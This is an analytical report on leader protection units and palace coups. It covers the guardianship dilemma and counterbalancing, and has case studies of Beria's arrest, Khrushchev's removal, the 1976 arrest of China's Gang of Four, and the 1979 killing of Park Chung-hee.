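# Leader Protection Units and Palace Coups

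## What leader protection units do and why rulers fear them

Leader protection units are armed bodies whose main task is to keep a ruler, and often other senior officials, physically safe. Some are small plain-clothes bodyguard services, and others include whole regiments. Well-known examples are China's Central Guard Bureau, the Communist Party body that protects the top leaders; the Ninth Directorate of the KGB, the Soviet security service; Russia's Federal Protective Service (FSO); and North Korea's Guard Command, which protects the ruling Kim family. Their members stand armed beside the ruler, know where he sleeps and choose the car he travels in, which helps them protect him from attack but would also help them seize him. In the preface to a later edition of *Coup d'État*, his 1968 handbook on coups, the strategist Edward Luttwak (2016) writes that the forces closest to a ruler are "potentially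 the most dangerous".

The Praetorian Guard, the elite bodyguard of the Roman emperors, killed several of the emperors it protected and once offered the throne to the highest bidder, according to *The Praetorian problem* in TheArticle. Constantine dissolved the Guard in the fourth century, but writers still call soldiers who install and remove rulers "praetorians".

### Palace coups and their neighbours

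In a palace coup, members of the ruling circle remove a ruler, usually by detention or ultimatum and with few troops. The plotters may be ministers, party secretaries, relatives or generals. In a military coup, officers lead and army units act openly in the streets. The distinction is blurred because ministers who plan an arrest need armed people to carry it out.

Scholars who count coups mostly group both kinds together. The most widely used definition, from Powell and Thyne (2011) in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, is an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting chief executive. They include civilians because civilian members of a government often start a coup alone, and the army decides later whether it succeeds. A military-only definition would therefore catch the successes and miss failures such as that of Senegal's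 prime minister Mamadou Dia in 1962. The political scientist Naunihal Singh uses a stricter definition, quoted at length by Anderson (2016) in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, which requires the involvement of some part of the military, police or security forces. Under this definition, a group of ministers who issue an ultimatum have not attempted a coup until guards, police or troops act with them.

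A mutiny has a smaller aim than a coup. Powell and Thyne give the example of Nepalese police who rose against their officers over bad food but never challenged the prime minister. Bodyguards who stop work over pay are mutineers, but if they lock the president in until he resigns, they have staged a coup. In a self-coup, the ruler himself breaks the law. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, defines it as a rapid move by a sitting leader to "overthrow" his own government and illegitimately keep or extend power, and lists 147 cases between 1950 and 2022. Self-coups put bodyguards in an awkward position because protecting the ruler may mean obstructing the law.

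Under Powell and Thyne's rules, a coup succeeds only if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the men who sidelined the Soviet president Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. The rules also leave out plots and rumours, because governments have reasons to invent them. When Powell and Thyne checked 1,259 alleged coups from earlier lists, they could not verify that 171 had happened at all, and in another 167 nobody had openly challenged the ruler. Stories about disloyal bodyguards are especially likely to be among these doubtful cases, since a plot inside a palace can end with a few quiet dismissals. A forced exit can also pass for something milder, and the Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook* (2018) has a separate category for rulers who resign under pressure amid public discontent.

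### The rings around a ruler

Four sets of armed people usually matter in a palace coup, and accounts of coups often run them together under the word "guards".

Close bodyguards form the innermost layer of protection. They travel with the ruler, number perhaps a few dozen on any shift, and can act within seconds, but they cannot hold a city. Around them are the residence troops, soldiers with heavier weapons who hold the gates and grounds of the palace or compound. Luttwak puts the inner palace force at several hundred at least and sometimes thousands, with better equipment and facilities than the regular army. Rulers sometimes disguise such a force with an ordinary unit name, such as the 27th Brigade, though everybody in the capital knows that the president's relatives command it. In this report, "leader protection unit" means the bodyguards and residence troops together.

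The capital garrison is larger and consists of army divisions, national guards or interior troops in or near the capital that can reinforce or overpower the leader's guards, or block the roads. The security service watches the bodyguards, the residence troops and the garrison. Luttwak calls this inward espionage the most valuable precaution against a coup, because plotters must first discuss who does what on the night and who gets which post the next day, and agents can overhear those talks or sit in on them. Its weakness is that the agents who spy on plotters are also in the best position to join them.

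These are functions, and one organisation may perform several. The KGB both watched the Soviet elite and, through the Ninth Directorate, guarded it.

Rulers layer their protection partly because they like to staff sensitive posts from their own family, tribe or sect, and such a group can be too small to fill every unit. James Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, calculates in *Coup-Proofing* (1999) that a community with Iraq's age structure must number more than 70,000 to fill one division with 10,000 men aged 20 to 39, even if every man of that age serves. Saddam Hussein's tribe made up about 0.1 percent of Iraq's population. A clan can fill a bodyguard and perhaps a palace regiment, but the ruler has to trust outsiders to fill a garrison.

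### The guard's five jobs

A protection unit has five jobs, and a disloyal or merely hesitant guard can turn each of them against the ruler.

1. Warning. The guard and the security service gather word of threats and decide how much of it reaches the ruler. An officer who hears of a plot can report it, sit on it or ask for a part in it.
2. Control of access. Guards decide who comes through the door and what they carry. A checkpoint that keeps out an arresting party will also keep out the ruler's friends.
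3. Armed defence. The guard has to resist for minutes or hours, until help comes or the ruler gets away. It can fail without anyone changing sides, if the men simply stay in their quarters.
4. Communications. Protection services often look after the ruler's secure telephones and radio links, and in Russia the FSO runs government communications as a whole. A ruler who cannot make a call cannot give orders, and has trouble proving that he is alive and free.
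5. Custody of the leader's person and movements. The guard picks the route, the aircraft and the room. "Stay here, it isn't safe outside" is an ordinary thing for a bodyguard to say. It is also what a jailer would say, and for the first few hours of a crisis an outsider may have no means of telling which of them is speaking.

Only armed defence needs much firepower. A small unit can do the other four tasks, so the number of guards and garrison troops is a poor guide to what a guard can do to the ruler it protects.

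### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. Machiavelli had already warned princes that a capable mercenary captain will pursue his own greatness at their expense, while an incapable one will ruin them. The standard conclusion is that a ruler with more enemies needs stronger guardians and therefore has more to fear from them.

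McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, dispute that conclusion with a simple model. A commander of competence $\theta$ controls resources $m$, and the ruler's own defences have size 1. If he rebels, he takes power with probability $\theta m/(\theta m+1)$. Whoever holds power must then face an outside threat of size $T$, foreign or domestic, which the commander defeats with probability $\theta m/(\theta m+T)$. Supreme power is worth 1 to him, loyal service under a surviving ruler is worth $b$, defeat is worth 0, and rebelling costs $c$. It follows that a coup pays only if

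$$\frac{\theta m}{\theta m+T}\left(\frac{\theta m}{\theta m+1}-b\right)>c.$$

If $\theta m=4$, $b=0.3$ and $c=0.2$, for example, the left side is 0.4 against a weak threat ($T=1$), and the commander rebels. Against a strong threat ($T=16$), it is 0.1, and he stays loyal because he would probably lose the throne after seizing it. A grave threat visible to everyone therefore helps to keep guardians loyal. The ruler is in danger when the commander knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who fears a strong enemy arms his commander heavily, and if the commander knows the enemy is weak, he has the means to rebel and little to fear afterwards.

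A bodyguard is an unusual case of the formula McMahon and Slantchev devised for armies, because the ruler has almost no defence against the people who defend him. A handful of guards can seize a president in his bedroom, but they must then face an army that did not ask them to do it, and a few hundred men have poor odds against several divisions. A guard commander therefore takes an enormous risk if he acts alone, but only a modest one if he acts for a group that already includes the generals. The information problem is also worse with bodyguards than with armies, because one of the guard's jobs is to warn of threats, so the ruler relies partly on people he fears to judge how much he has to fear from everyone else.

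Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that this dilemma is less severe in regimes that took power through rebellion. Rebel leaders have to give their commanders real authority during a long war, and after victory their shared history makes a deal to share power believable.

### Setting guards against guards

Coup-proofing refers to measures that make a coup harder to plan or less likely to succeed. One of the oldest is hiring men with no local ties. Byzantine emperors recruited Norsemen, and the Ayyubid sultan al-Adil valued one mamluk, a slave soldier of the royal bodyguard, above a thousand sons. The mamluks later overthrew his descendants. TheArticle explains that foreign guards who stay long enough put down roots and acquire interests of their own.

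The most common modern answer is counterbalancing, in which a ruler keeps armed forces outside the regular army's chain of command to check it. The political scientist Erica De Bruin described it to Hamilton College as dividing the state's coercive power among several competing organisations. A presidential guard is often one of them. Quinlivan adds security agencies with overlapping duties that watch the army and one another, each reporting separately to the leadership. Syria under the Assads had five by Luttwak's count, and Yasser Arafat, who ran the small Palestinian administration of the 1990s, had about twelve. Rulers keep several agencies so that an agent thinking of joining a plot has to worry that a fellow plotter reports to a rival agency.

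Quinlivan points to Syria as a success. By his count, it had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Assad took power in the last of them and was still ruling when Quinlivan wrote in 1999. But one long-lived regime is weak evidence about which of its many precautions worked, and such precautions have serious drawbacks. Luttwak describes states where a birthday party attended by officers of the army, the national guard and the gendarmerie may lead to interrogations. Forces that are forbidden to talk to each other fight badly together. De Bruin says in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021) that counterbalancing makes coups less likely to succeed, but can breed the resentment that provokes new ones and can turn a failed coup into a civil war.

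In *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, published in The Strategy Bridge, Emily VanMeter describes two ways that counterbalancing the army with separate forces might work. Plotters may struggle to coordinate because the forces' commanders seldom meet, and the separate forces may resist a coup because a new regime could disband them. In the sixteen coup attempts that De Bruin examined closely, the fear of losing out was much more prominent. Hamilton College, describing an earlier article by De Bruin, also reported that counterbalancing mainly gives some soldiers a reason to resist. Privileges that end with the ruler may therefore secure a palace guard's loyalty better than an oath, at least until plotters offer to continue them.

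### Backing the winner

Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) treats coups as coordination games, situations in which each player's best move depends on what the others do. Other scholars had treated them as battles, which the stronger side wins, or as a kind of election, in which officers side with the cause they prefer. Once a coup is under way, a colonel who backs the loser will lose his career or his life, so his opinion of the president affects his choice less than his guess about what the other colonels will do, and they are guessing about him too. The same colonels, with the same opinions of the president, can keep him in power if they all expect him to survive or bring him down if they all expect him to fall.

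Plotters therefore try to make their success look inevitable. Singh calls this "making a fact", and a reviewer in Australian Outlook describes it as bluffing senior officers into thinking that most of the army has already gone over. Soldiers who see the president live on television, free and giving orders, will think the coup is in trouble, but they will think it is succeeding if he reads out a resignation. Control of communications and custody of the ruler are therefore as important as weapons. This effect on soldiers' beliefs may partly explain why plotters who capture the leader succeed more often, as Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, found across 387 coup attempts.

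As War on the Rocks noted, Singh set out to explain how coups succeed or fail, which other scholars had neglected. But the main evidence is ten coups and coup attempts in Ghana, where officers had plenty of practice at judging how a coup was going. Anderson objects that game theory has to start from how a society understands coups, since a country used to bloodless coups differs from one where a coup is a complete break with the past. Bodyguards raise a further difficulty because they are beside the ruler and may have to choose a side before they can see which way others are leaning.

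### Who decides?

These ideas lead to four rival answers to the question of who settles a palace coup.

One possibility is that the guards themselves decide whether a palace coup succeeds. If so, the outcome should depend on what the guards on duty do, even when they disobey their superiors, and plotters should fail wherever the rank and file resist.

Another answer is that the commander decides what the guards do, because the men obey whichever officer holds the post. Plotters therefore need to win over, replace or deceive only one person. This answer is the most relevant to machine guards, because someone would still control them.

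On a more hard-headed view, bodyguards can delay an arrest or carry one out, but the garrison or the army, as the larger force, determines whether it lasts. A guard that resisted without outside help would only delay the ruler's fall.

Singh argues that beliefs about who is winning decide a coup's outcome. If so, units should shift allegiance in clusters after a broadcast, a rumour or a visible defection, often before anyone has fired, and the balance of forces on paper should be a poor predictor of who wins.

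The four are hard to distinguish in practice. A guard commander may change sides because he has heard that tanks are coming, while the tank commander may have set out because he heard that the guard had changed sides. It helps to know who moved first, what he knew at the time, and whether anyone under him refused to follow, but these are also the details participants have most reason to lie about afterwards.

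## The Soviet model and the arrest of the Gang of Four, 1953 to 1976

After Stalin died in March 1953, his successors were protected by guards who answered to one of them, Lavrentii Beria. As head of the Ministry of Internal Affairs, Beria controlled the political police and the Kremlin guard. His rivals wanted to remove him, but Nikita Khrushchev recalled that a simple vote was too risky, because Beria could order his guards to arrest them as soon as anyone raised the question. *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (Torigian, 2022) describes how they used the army to overcome Beria's control of the guard. On 26 June, officers including Marshal Georgii Zhukov and General Kirill Moskalenko waited nearby while the Presidium, the party's ruling committee, met, then came in on a signal and seized Beria.

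The officers then had to get their prisoner past the Kremlin guards. They held him in a lounge until about midnight, when thirty armed officers relieved the guards outside, whom he had tried to signal. Two tank divisions entered Moscow, and the army replaced the leaders' bodyguards and surrounded the ministry's buildings. The political police did not try to rescue him.

Khrushchev's own removal in October 1964 required no soldiers. The KGB by then ran both the Ninth Directorate and the government's telephone lines, and its chairman, Vladimir Semichastny, had joined Leonid Brezhnev's plot. When his colleagues called Khrushchev back from a holiday on the Black Sea, the plotters thus had control of his guards and of the lines on which he might have sought help. Semichastny later said that he had also changed the guards at Khrushchev's home and country house. He had reason to exaggerate his part,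 but Khrushchev certainly gave up after two days of meetings, without being arrested. Semichastny's support goes a long way to explain why this removal needed no tanks, unlike the one in 1953, when the plotters' target was the head of the guards.

### A guard service on the Soviet pattern

According to Wikipedia's *Central Guard Bureau*, China's Communist Party set up a separate security bureau in March 1953, the month Stalin died, for Zhongnanhai, the walled compound in Beijing where the leaders lived and worked. It modelled the bureau on the KGB's guard directorate. The KGB did not exist until 1954, so the model must have been the guard department of an earlier Soviet ministry. The bureau also had a police title, the Ninth Bureau of the Ministry of Public Security.

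Mao Zedong had built up a guard force from 1938, but in 1949 two of his colleagues merged it into a larger, more professional security service in which he had less say. In May 1953, according to Wikipedia's *Central Guard Regiment*, he created a new regiment under the party's guard bureau, which later became famous by its cover number, Unit 8341. The regiment formally answered to several bodies. The army supplied recruits and stores, and the ministry supplied little more than the title, but Mao controlled the regiment through Wang Dongxing, who had handled his security since the wartime years in Yan'an. Mao appointed the commanders and favoured recruits from poor peasant families. He met new men in person until 1969, and he made sure that they and their relatives got material help.

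In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, tried and failed to put the regiment under the Beijing garrison, which had only ever given it logistical support. Mao purged Peng the same year. The army commanded the regiment for a time while Wang was away in the provinces, until Mao recalled him in September 1960 to purge the regiment. In April 1964 Wang took charge of the Ninth Bureau. He merged it with the Eighth, which guarded lower-ranking officials, and dismissed opponents in the process.

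In November 1965 Wang took a more unusual post, as director of the party's General Office. According to the book chapter *The authority, functions and political intrigues of the General Office*, this office organises the top leaders' meetings, moves their secret papers and manages their encrypted telephones. In October 1969 the party merged the Ninth Bureau and the guard regiment into a guard department inside the General Office. The regiment had begun in 1953 with about 1,000 men to protect five leaders, and by 1969 it had about 8,000.

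Zhang Yaoci was the regiment's formal commander, but Wang Dongxing outranked him and also ran the office that notified leaders of when and where to meet. Wang could therefore summon the leaders himself, whereas Semichastny could surround Khrushchev and listen to his calls but had to rely on politicians to bring Khrushchev to Moscow. Mao valued having someone familiar in Wang's role and once remarked, "I'm used to having Dongxing at my side."

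### Why the plotters chose an arrest

Mao died on 9 September 1976. His chosen successor was the premier, Hua Guofeng. Hua's rivals were Mao's widow, Jiang Qing, and three men who had risen with her during the Cultural Revolution: Zhang Chunqiao, Wang Hongwen and Yao Wenyuan. Their enemies called them the Gang of Four. Hua's most important ally was Ye Jianying, a 79-year-old marshal whom the old generals regarded as their informal leader.

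A vote would have been the regular way to remove the four, but it was risky. The Gang held two of the four remaining seats on the Politburo's Standing Committee. In the wider Politburo, by Torigian's count, Hua had at least six votes in Beijing to the Gang's four, but the losing side could then have appealed to the Central Committee, a much larger body. The veteran planner Chen Yun went through its membership list and concluded that Hua's side could not be sure of winning there.

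The plotters had another Soviet precedent in mind. In 1957 most of the Presidium had turned against Khrushchev, and he survived because Zhukov flew Central Committee members to Moscow in military aircraft and they overruled the Presidium. Wu De, the party chief of Beijing, had been inclined to deal with the Gang of Four through a meeting. In late September 1976 the vice-premier Li Xiannian asked him whether he knew how Khrushchev had come to power, and by his own account Wu De knew the story well. Hua, Li and Wu De decided to arrest the four.

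Accounts differ over who brought in Wang Dongxing. According to the chronology in *Smashing the Gang of Four*, a Wikipedia article that draws heavily on official Chinese histories, Hua approached him directly within days of Mao's death, and Wang agreed. Hua had just visited Li, on the pretext of a hospital check-up, and asked him to sound out Ye. *Chinas Militär in der Kulturrevolution* (Scharping 2001) gives Ye a much larger role. In this version, General Wang Zhen proposed the Gang's removal to Ye in the spring of 1976, while Mao was still alive, and then won over Wang Dongxing, whom he had known for years. Hua joined only after Mao's death, once Ye had promised to support him as party chairman.

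Scharping takes most of the new detail from Fan Shuo's biography of Ye, published by the Central Party School. Shan Shilian (單世聯, 2002), in *眼底吳鉤看不休*, warns that Fan's books on Ye stay within the limits of official propaganda. He points out that one of them credits a poem about a journey abroad to a man who was then in political disgrace and could not have travelled. Torigian also thinks that earlier scholars overstated Ye's importance. The account centred on Hua is therefore the stronger of the two, although parts of it rely on people who were close to him.

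Wang was helping by 23 September, when he gave Hua written records of Mao's criticisms of the Gang. The records were meant for use at a meeting, so Wang had apparently committed himself to the Gang's removal before anyone had decided to use his guards for it. On 2 October Ye came to Wang's office in Zhongnanhai, and that evening Wang went to Hua's house to talk with Hua and Wu De. The first idea was to wait until about ten days after the National Day holiday on 1 October. Ye argued for acting sooner, and on 4 October Hua set a limit of two days. Ye then went straight to Wang to check the details of the plan.

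### The evening of 6 October

At three in the afternoon on 6 October, the General Office summoned the members of the Standing Committee to Huairen Hall, inside Zhongnanhai. The agenda was the fifth volume of Mao's *Selected Works* and the site of his mausoleum, and nobody who claimed to be Mao's heir could skip a meeting on those subjects. Yao did not belong to the committee, but he ran the party's propaganda, so an invitation to discuss a book would not have seemed odd to him. The writer Han Suyin adds that the Gang had regarded Wang Dongxing as an ally and did not suspect him.

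Wang briefed his men that afternoon, and tasks were assigned at a small meeting at five o'clock. The number of men he chose is uncertain. Scharping mentions "some guards" in the hall with him, and *Smashing the Gang of Four* describes several agents handling one prisoner, but neither gives a total. Both describe small teams making the arrests, with most of the regiment taking no part in them.

Wang reached the hall at 6.30, Ye at 7.20 and Hua at 7.40. In Scharping's reconstruction, somebody had removed all the furniture except two sofas facing the entrance and had put a screen across the room. Hua and Ye sat on the sofas, and Wang hid behind the screen with his guards. Zhang Chunqiao came in first and looked for a seat but found none. Hua stood up and read out a short arrest order, and the guards took Zhang away. Wang Hongwen arrived a little later and was arrested the same way. Guards stopped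 Yao at the entrance to the building. Scharping drily observes that an ordinary Politburo member did not rank high enough for the two leaders to arrest him in person.

*Smashing the Gang of Four* gives a different sequence. Wang Hongwen and Yao arrived at about 8.30 and Zhang shortly afterwards. Wang Hongwen's bodyguards waited outside the courtyard, as requested. Agents grabbed him in the corridor, and he punched and kicked them, protesting that he had come for the meeting. While Hua was reading the order, Wang broke free and threw himself at Ye, but the guards brought him down before he reached him. The plotters had expected he might fight. When someone asked beforehand what to do if Wang carried a gun, Ye replied, "Beat him to death," according to Torigian.

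The bodyguards in the courtyard mattered more to Wang Hongwen's arrest than the scuffle did. The Central Guard Bureau chose and controlled the bodyguards of the people it protected, so Wang Hongwen's were very probably Wang Dongxing's subordinates. For the arrest to succeed, they only had to follow orders and stay where they were.

Two well-known books give still other accounts. The historian Immanuel Hsü wrote that Wang Hongwen killed two of the guards who came to arrest him and was wounded himself, although the coup is usually described as bloodless. Han Suyin placed the arrests in the lobby of the Great Hall of the People, on Tiananmen Square. Neither writer was there, and both published before many of the participants' memoirs had come out in China. Scharping's sources and the later Chinese accounts agree that the arrests took place in Huairen Hall, so the location is fairly certain.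 The order of arrival is less certain, and Hsü appears to be the only source for the guards' deaths.

A separate team arrested Jiang Qing at home. The Chinese accounts place her in a building in Zhongnanhai, a short distance from the hall, while Han Suyin puts her at the Fisherman's Terrace guesthouse compound. She asked to read the order a second time. Then she wrote to Hua that people claiming to act on his orders had put her in isolation, and that she did not know whether the Central Committee had decided this. In fact, neither that committee nor the full Politburo had voted on it. Ye and Hua were waiting in the hall, and according to Scharping the tension eased only when they heard that the guards had her. She was held at a secret location for nearly eight months before being transferred to Qincheng Prison.

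### The garrison and the broadcasting station

Wang's guards could seize four people, but the Gang's allies ran much of the press and could have raised an alarm, so the plotters used other forces against them. A few days before the arrests, Hua had secretly called in Wu Zhong, the commander of the Beijing garrison, and won his support. According to Wikipedia, the guard regiment arrested the Gang, while the garrison rounded up followers and took over the media.

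At ten that evening Geng Biao, a party official and former general, arrived at the Central People's Broadcasting Station. He handed a warrant from Hua to Deng Gang, the director of the Central Broadcasting Bureau, and sent in people to take control of the station. Scharping adds that he brought troops and also occupied the official news agency. Torigian confirms that men from the garrison helped seize the central radio and television stations, while Chi Haotian, a political officer of the Beijing Military Region, led the takeover of the *People's Daily*. Civilians took part too. *How the Guangming Daily Was Taken Over* (Sun and Sun, 2010) records the memories of a party personnel official whom the new leaders sent to purge another national newspaper.

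Hua's men seized the radio station to keep the arrests quiet, whereas plotters usually seize one to announce that they have won, as one would expect from Singh's theory of coups as coordination games. The party sent out no general notice of the arrests until 18 October, and the press and radio reported them on the 21st. In the meantime, the Gang's allies in Shanghai, where they had an armed militia, had to work out for themselves what had happened.

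One of the Shanghai radicals wondered whether the marshals or the regional commanders had arrested the four. Wang Hongwen's secretary, Liao Zukang, suspected the guards. He reasoned that Unit 8341 was "extremely powerful" and obeyed Wang Dongxing, and that nobody could have brought the four down so quickly without him. Some of the radicals wanted to fight on to set an example. On 13 October Ma Tianshui, one of the city's leaders, told them that they did not control the army and that the militia could not resist it, and the radicals gave in.

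### Agents or deciders?

There is no sign that the ordinary guards decided anything themselves or that any of them refused orders. Mao had picked them, helped their families and shaken many of their hands, yet within a month of his death they locked up his widow. They may have believed that he would have wanted it. Ye told the Politburo as much that night to justify the arrests, and the guards may have heard something similar. Whatever loyalty the regiment had felt towards Mao, Wang's orders were enough after Mao died, which supports the view that a guard unit's commander matters more than the feelings of its members.

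Wang's own role is harder to determine. Hua and Ye made the political decisions: that the four had to be removed, that they should be arrested, and when. Wang worked out how to do it. Torigian gives him and his men "the lion's share of the credit" for the operation and considers it impossible without them, but treats Hua as the one who made the decision and the guard as carrying it out.

But Wang was free to refuse when Hua asked for his help in September, and he had a Politburo vote of his own as well as the guards. Refusal would have been mutiny if the Politburo had voted for the arrests, but it had not. The article *"Smashing the Gang of Four" Revisited*, in *Modern China Studies*, argues from the participants' memoirs that Hua's side usurped power by military force while Jiang's group was seeking it through legitimate procedures. One can accept the point about Hua while doubting the Gang's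 respect for procedure. The Politburo met only after the arrests, at Ye's house outside the city, and sat until after four in the morning. It made Hua party chairman, and a party plenum approved the purge nine months later.

The army contributed mainly by shaping what others expected, and no army unit entered Huairen Hall. On 5 October Ye told General Yang Chengwu to stay by the telephone and keep control of the army, navy and air force. He had already sent the air force's political commissar from hospital back to his post. Torigian thinks Hua would almost certainly not have dared to act without this backing. The historians Shi Yun and Li Danhui, whom he quotes, take a slightly different view. They think Hua might conceivably have destroyed the Gang without Ye, but could not have consolidated his power afterwards.

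One story would give the army a more active role. According to *Smashing the Gang of Four*, Mao's nephew Mao Yuanxin ordered a tank division from the north-east to Beijing on 2 October, and Ye had it turned back. The story deserves some suspicion because it made the arrests look like self-defence, and because Torigian, who follows the most detailed Chinese and Western studies, finds that the Gang was not preparing a coup. Hua may have sincerely feared one, however. In 1999 he was still telling a colleague that he had worried about contacts between Zhang Chunqiao's brother and a tank division near the capital.

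### If Wang had refused

If Wang had declined but kept quiet, Hua would have lost the guards, the convincing invitation and one of his six reliable votes. He could have gone back to the idea of a meeting, with a smaller majority and the same risk of an appeal to the Central Committee. Or he could have copied the Soviet plotters of 1953 and used soldiers against the guards' wishes.

Wu Zhong's garrison was the obvious force for that, but the task was harder than the one Zhukov had faced. The Soviet officers had to seize one man who was already in a room with them, while Hua had to catch four people, each living behind at least two layers of guards. Wang also controlled the compound where the leaders met. Garrison troops might have managed it by stopping cars on the road or making the arrests at a meeting outside Zhongnanhai, but they would have needed more men and luck, and the Gang would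 have had more time to telephone Shanghai.

A hostile refusal would have been much more dangerous, because Wang could have warned the Gang or arrested the plotters himself. Ye seems to have thought about his own safety. He had guns brought in through Macao for his defence, moved between several houses, some in army territory in the Western Hills, and played Peking opera loudly to cover his conversations. Wang would probably have found Hua easier to seize than Ye.

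Even so, Wang and the Gang probably could not have held on for long. Zhang headed the army's political department but complained that the post made him a rubber stamp. Yao wrote in his diary that he had no iron in his hand, only a pen. Wang would have been defending four unpopular politicians with a few thousand guards against most of the country's generals, the predicament that makes guard commanders reluctant to act alone. He might have bargained, offering the Gang's safety or Hua's in return for his own.

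In December 1977, Hua told a colleague, Hu Yaobang, that letting matters drift would have led to civil war. He said the Gang would have lost, but the damage would have been too great. He was defending an illegal act that had won him the leadership of China, so his certainty is weak evidence. But Shanghai did have an armed militia and people who wanted to use it, and they gave up only after the four had disappeared and the army had stayed united. If Wang had refused, the generals would probably still have beaten the Gang, but it would have taken longer than one evening and might have required a battle for Zhongnanhai.

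## The killing of Park Chung-hee and the Seoul coup of December 1979

The Beijing plotters needed the head of the guards on their side, but in Seoul three years later he was one of the targets. On 26 October 1979 Kim Jae-gyu, the director of South Korea's intelligence agency, shot President Park Chung-hee and his chief bodyguard, Cha Ji-chul, at a private dinner. Both men died, but Kim was arrested before dawn. On 12 December Chun Doo-hwan, the general investigating the murder, arrested the head of the army and became the country's real ruler without harming the new president.

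### Four services around one president

Park was a general who had taken power in a coup in 1961, so he knew the army could overthrow him. A constitution he introduced in 1972 let him rule by emergency decree and stay in office indefinitely. He relied for protection on four armed bodies whose chiefs competed for his favour.

The Korean Central Intelligence Agency (KCIA) had the widest reach. Park's government created it in 1961 to coordinate all intelligence work, including the military's, and its agents soon spent much of their time tapping telephones, torturing suspects and bribing or blackmailing opposition politicians. Kim, a former lieutenant general and an old friend of Park's, had run it since 1976.

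Cha's Presidential Security Service supplied Park's close bodyguards. He took it over in 1974, after a gunman killed Park's wife, Yuk Young-soo, while trying to assassinate Park. Cha then acquired tanks, helicopters and troops from the army, enough by some accounts to form a division.

Park relied on the army's Defense Security Command, which looked for plots among officers, to guard against a coup. Kim had once headed its forerunner, and Chun became head of the Command in 1979.

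The fourth body, the Capital Garrison Command, guarded Seoul. Two of its regiments, the 30th and 33rd Security Groups, were stationed near the Blue House, the presidential compound, and served as residence troops. Chun had commanded the 30th's predecessor in the 1960s and had later served under Cha in the Presidential Security Service, so he had friends in both the guard and the army.

This counterbalancing made a joint plot difficult, but it also gave the chiefs reasons to hate one another.

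### The man at the door

Cha was at Park's side every day and became his most trusted adviser. He used this position to move into the KCIA's political work and to belittle Kim Jae-gyu in public. When the main opposition party chose a leader in 1979, the KCIA backed a moderate, while Cha schemed separately. Kim Young-sam, whom the KCIA had wanted to stop, won, and Cha blamed the agency.

In October Park's party expelled Kim Young-sam from the National Assembly for urging the United States to stop supporting Park. Cha had pushed for the expulsion, and Kim Jae-gyu had feared it would be a disaster. On 16 October protests broke out in Busan, Kim Young-sam's home town, and people set fire to about thirty police stations over several days. After visiting Busan, Kim Jae-gyu told Park that ordinary citizens had joined the protests and that the unrest would spread to five other large cities, including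 Seoul. By Kim Jae-gyu's account, Cha answered that a million or two deaths would make little difference, citing the massacres in Cambodia, and Park said he would personally order the security forces to shoot if the situation got worse.

Kim is the main source for that conversation, and he described it while on trial for his life. But other evidence supports the broader claim that Park regularly preferred Cha's hard line. After an intelligence chief brings a ruler bad news and leaves, the chief bodyguard is still in the room and can tell the ruler what to make of it.

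Cha also controlled physical access to Park. On the morning of 26 October, Park was due to open a dam and a television transmitter. Kim expected to go along because the transmitter came under the KCIA, but Cha would not let him ride in Park's helicopter, and Kim stayed in Seoul.

### Dinner at Gungjeong-dong

Park held private banquets about ten times a month, some of them at a KCIA safe house in Gungjeong-dong, next to the Blue House. The KCIA employed the cook, the drivers and the gate guards. Although Cha could keep Kim off a helicopter, that evening he took the president and four bodyguards into a building staffed by Kim's employees.

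Kim learned of the dinner that afternoon. Within fifteen minutes he telephoned General Jeong Seung-hwa, the army chief of staff, and invited him to eat with the KCIA's deputy director in another building in the same compound. Shortly before the meal, he told Park's chief secretary, Kim Gye-won, that he was going to get rid of Cha. The secretary did nothing, and it is unclear whether he misheard, misunderstood or chose to ignore the remark.

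The four men sat down at about six, and a singer and a student guitarist joined them half an hour later. Park complained that Kim Young-sam ought to be in prison and that the KCIA should be more threatening. During the meal Kim Jae-gyu went out and fetched a pistol from behind the books in his office. He then told two trusted subordinates, Park Seon-ho, a former marine colonel, and Park Heung-ju, an army colonel who served as his secretary, that he would kill the president and Cha that night. They had thirty minutes to prepare and were to deal with the bodyguards when they heard shots.

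Both men were shocked. Kim told them that the army chief of staff, Jeong, and the deputy director were there too. They were, but Jeong was eating dinner and knew nothing of any plot. Kim let two frightened men believe that the army had already joined, a small-scale version of what Singh calls "making a fact." They recruited two more, the head of the safe house's guards and a driver due to marry the following month.

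At 7.40 Kim shouted "Insolent!" at Cha and shot him in the arm, then shot Park in the chest. His pistol then jammed. Cha, who had no gun, ran to the bathroom, and Kim went out and came back with Park Seon-ho's revolver. By then Cha had come out to look for a bodyguard. He held up a piece of furniture to defend himself, but Kim shot him in the abdomen and then shot the president in the head.

The bodyguards could not help. Park Seon-ho was holding two of them at gunpoint in their waiting room. One was a friend, and he had hoped to talk them into surrendering, but when the other reached for a weapon, Park Seon-ho killed them both. Park Heung-ju and two other KCIA men burst into the kitchen, where they killed one bodyguard and left for dead a second, who survived with a flesh wound. Six people died in all, including a presidential driver shot outside.

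The sequence of events is fairly well established because several survivors who had no part in the plot described what they saw. The exact words spoken are less certain, since many come from statements that the KCIA men made to military investigators under Chun, who later found a story of conspiracy useful.

Nobody in Park's guard changed sides that night. The KCIA men chose the building and fired first, which gave them a decisive advantage over guards who thought they were among colleagues. Cha's tanks and helicopters played no part. The four gunmen killed on half an hour's notice because their superior told them to, just as Wang Dongxing's men had made arrests on his orders.

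### Kim without an army

Kim, with blood on his shirt, ran to the building where Jeong was dining and told him there was an emergency. At about five past eight they were in a car together. Kim gestured that Park was dead but did not say who had killed him. He warned that North Korea might attack if it heard the news, and urged Jeong to have martial law declared at once.

The car set off for KCIA headquarters on Namsan, a hill in central Seoul, then turned towards army headquarters in Yongsan. Kim would have been among his own men at Namsan, with the army chief as his guest or prisoner, but at Yongsan he was a visitor. Writers have puzzled over why he accepted the change, but imposing martial law required the army in any case, and he seems to have believed that Jeong would side with him. Both Jeong and Kim Gye-won had been appointed on his recommendation.

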